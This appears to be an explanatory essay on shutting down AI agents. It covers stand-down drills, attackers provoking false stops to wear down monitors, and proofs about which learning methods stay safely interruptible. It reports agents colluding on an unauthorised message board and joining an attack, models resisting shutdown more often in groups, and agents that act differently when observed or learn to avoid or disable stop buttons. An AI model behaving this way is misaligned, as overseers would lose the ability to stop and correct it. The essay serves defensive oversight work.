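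### Stand-down drills for groups of agents

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a *stand-down drill*, in which an organisation orders its AI agents to stop and then checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer reach its systems. The organisation has to run the drill while the agents are working as a team. In the July incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Stopping those agents one at a time in a laboratory would have revealed little about how to stop them together.

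A large drill also finds rare faults. If a stop fails to reach one agent in 200, a drill with ten agents has a 5% chance of revealing the fault, while a drill with 700 agents has a 97% chance.

The people running the drill should check the systems that the agents act on, because a status page can be as misleading as the rig's panel:

| What the drill must verify | How to check | What a status page may not show |
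|---|---|---|
| Access has gone | Try each agent's keys on a harmless test record | An outside service still accepts a withdrawn key |
| Activity has ended | Look for new changes at the bank, in the database and in outgoing e-mail | A script is still uploading files |
| Sub-agents have stopped | Compare what is running with a list of every agent that started before the drill | One sub-agent had registered as a separate job |
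| Nothing restarts | Keep watching for longer than the longest restart delay | The scheduler has given the task to a new agent |

Before a drill, the company needs to know what result a working stop would produce. It can start a known number of agents on harmless tasks, have some of them start sub-agents and schedule one action for after the stop. If it started 60 agents and can account for only 58 after the stop, it has to find the other two before it can call the drill a success. The first drills should use copies of real data, since a faulty stop could leave real payments half made.

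Drills should also test people, at unexpected times and with some of the usual staff absent. The agents should get no warning either, because some AI systems may act differently when observed, according to research cited by Financial Express.

### Stops that somebody triggers on purpose

An attacker who wants to halt a service may not need to break into it if she can make its monitor stop it. She might send an agent messages that look dangerous but do nothing, in the same way that a prankster sets off a fire alarm to empty a building. Security engineers treat this as a problem of *availability*, the share of the time that a service can do its work:

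availability = running time / (running time + stopped time)

Suppose an attacker triggers a stop after every four hours of work. If each review and restart takes an hour, the service is available 80% of the time. Cutting that hour to ten minutes raises availability to 96%. If each stop still lasts an hour but halts only one of 50 equal agents, the fleet keeps 99.6% of its capacity. Limiting the scope of each stop therefore helps more than hurrying the reviewers, who, if rushed, might let through a real attack hidden among the decoys.

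The stop should apply to whatever the evidence points to. A suspicious message is evidence against its sender, but not against the agent that received it unless the agent has begun to act on it. The software can set the message aside and let the agent continue other customers' work. After several alarms from one sender, it can hold everything from that sender for review. An attacker can open new accounts, so it also helps to limit new senders.

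If sending a decoy message is free and each false stop costs the company $10, an attacker can cost the company $10,000 a day by sending a thousand messages, without spending anything. Requiring senders to register, or limiting how many messages they can send, makes the attack more expensive. Keeping the exact conditions for a stop confidential also slows an attacker down, but it gives only modest protection because she can learn them by trial and error.

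Anyone who could provoke enough blocks in auto mode would also weaken the check, because after repeated blocks the decisions pass to the user, who is much worse than the classifier at spotting dangerous commands. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test attacks that hid instructions in web pages and other material, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But an attempt succeeded only if it led to a harmful action such as leaking data, so an attack that merely stopped the agent would have counted as a failed attempt.

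Companies should be slow to make the monitor less sensitive for everyone in response to false alarms, because an attacker may be counting on that response. A burglar can set off an alarm night after night until the owner switches it off, and then break in. Staff who bypass the monitor during an attack need the same permit as for any other bypass, with a substitute for the monitor and an expiry.

### How being stopped can bias a learning agent

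In *reinforcement learning*, an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. If people sometimes stop it, it also learns from the rewards it loses. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, the more important job. On half of its trips outside it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it in.

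With those interruptions, trying to fetch a box earns 0.5 on average, ignoring the time spent going out. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors and sort boxes, although nobody wanted it to change its priorities. In a worse case, an agent might learn to disable the stop button. It could also learn to seek interruptions if they led to higher rewards. The goal in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which describes simple test environments for such problems, is an agent that does neither.

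Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving the interrupted trips out of the training data is likely to introduce a bias too. For example, if a monitor mostly stops payments to new suppliers, removing the stopped tasks leaves the agent with few examples of new suppliers to learn from.

Their own solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour. When a person presses the button, the agent follows a separate set of instructions for a while, such as to stand still or back away from a cliff. They call a learner *safely interruptible* if, after many interruptions, it still learns to behave as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates its next action.

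### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

*Q-learning* and *Sarsa* are two standard methods of reinforcement learning. Both keep a table of estimates, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of how much reward will follow if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, they move the estimate part of the way towards a target:

Q-learning's target = *r* + *γ* × (the highest *Q* among the actions available next)

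Sarsa's target = *r* + *γ* × (the *Q* of the action that the agent actually takes next)

Here *r* is the reward just received, and *γ* is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. An interruption changes the agent's next action but not the best action available, so it affects Sarsa's target but not Q-learning's.

The proof that Sarsa fails uses a small example, which can be pictured as a robot with two rooms. If the robot stays in the first room, it earns 0.9 at every step. If it moves back and forth between the rooms, it earns 1 at every step, but people may interrupt it in the second room, in which case it earns nothing for that step. With a discount of 0.5, staying is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + …, or 1.8, while moving without interruptions is worth 2.

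Suppose that the robot has just entered the second room. Its best action there is worth 2, and the action that an interruption forces on it is worth 1:

| What happens in the second room | Q-learning's target for entering | Sarsa's target for entering |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody interrupts | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |
| Somebody interrupts | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |
| Average, if people interrupt half the time | 2 | 1.75 |

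Q-learning still assigns a higher value to entering the second room (2) than to staying in the first (1.8). Sarsa assigns entering a value of 1.75 or less, so the robot learns to stay in the first room, where nobody interrupts it.

A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. When somebody interrupts the agent, the modified method calculates the target from an action the agent would have chosen itself, not from the one forced on it. The agent still carries out the forced action but no longer learns to avoid the place where it was interrupted.

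### What the proof does not cover

The result for Q-learning holds only *in the limit*. The bias disappears as learning continues without end, but the agent may avoid interruptions for a long time. The proof also assumes that the environment is finite, that the agent keeps trying every action, and that it can always get from any situation to any other. A robot that can fall off a cliff does not meet the last condition. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result for an idealised agent in a much wider class of environments, but no real computer could run that agent.

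The proof also lets the agent ignore some stop orders, at a rate that falls towards zero, and this condition is harder to accept for an emergency stop. The proof needs it because a robot that people always stopped at the warehouse door would never learn what fetching a box is worth. Under one of the paper's schedules, with its constant set to 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of orders after a million steps. That is worse than the earlier example of a stop that breaks once in ten years and is tested only once a year. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the rate could fall faster. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) raises a similar objection, that their method works only if the new parameter changes slowly enough.

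The proof covers particular learning methods. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether every method can easily be made safely interruptible, and mention those that adjust behaviour directly, without a table of values. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists policy gradient, which is one such method, and Sarsa among those that are not safely interruptible unless modified. This limits how far the proof applies to today's AI agents, because developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods.

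The result also doesn't cover stops that the agent can expect. A company that halts its agent every night at two o'clock wants the agent to finish or save its work beforehand rather than carry on as if no stop were coming. An agent that is indifferent to being stopped also has no reason to protect the stop. It might delete the stop program just to free up disk space.

When several agents learn independently, each treats the others as part of its surroundings, so stopping one changes what the rest learn. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that such agents can still be safely interruptible if they can detect interruptions and leave the affected observations out of their learning. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that agents can resist human intervention as a group even if each would accept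 it alone. The shutdown experiment that Financial Express reported is consistent with this argument, since models interfered far more often in runs with several agents than in control runs.

### A stop that needs no cooperation

The bias arises only if the agent learns from its interruptions, so a company can interrupt an agent after training without changing what it has learned. But many companies use records of past work to train the next version. If they score every stopped task as a failure, they teach that version the same lesson the warehouse robot learned. In the invented example, where only one stop in 450 is correct, the next version would learn mostly to avoid harmless work that the monitor flags, or to do it in ways that the monitor does not detect. Companies should at least record which stops were false and score those tasks separately.

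The stop should work even if the agent ignores it, for example by revoking the agent's keys or cutting off its access to the model. Nobody can yet be sure what a large model has learned about being stopped, and its next version may have learned something else. Training an agent to accept a stop is still worthwhile, because a cooperative agent can save its work and report what it has left unfinished.

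Homeland Security News Wire advises organisations to give agents no access until they are sure the agents will obey an order to stop. A drill can apply a stricter test by using a simple program to play a disobedient agent. The program ignores every message, retries each refused request and starts a copy of itself when its process ends. If the stop halts the program and all its copies, it does not depend on an agent being willing to obey.
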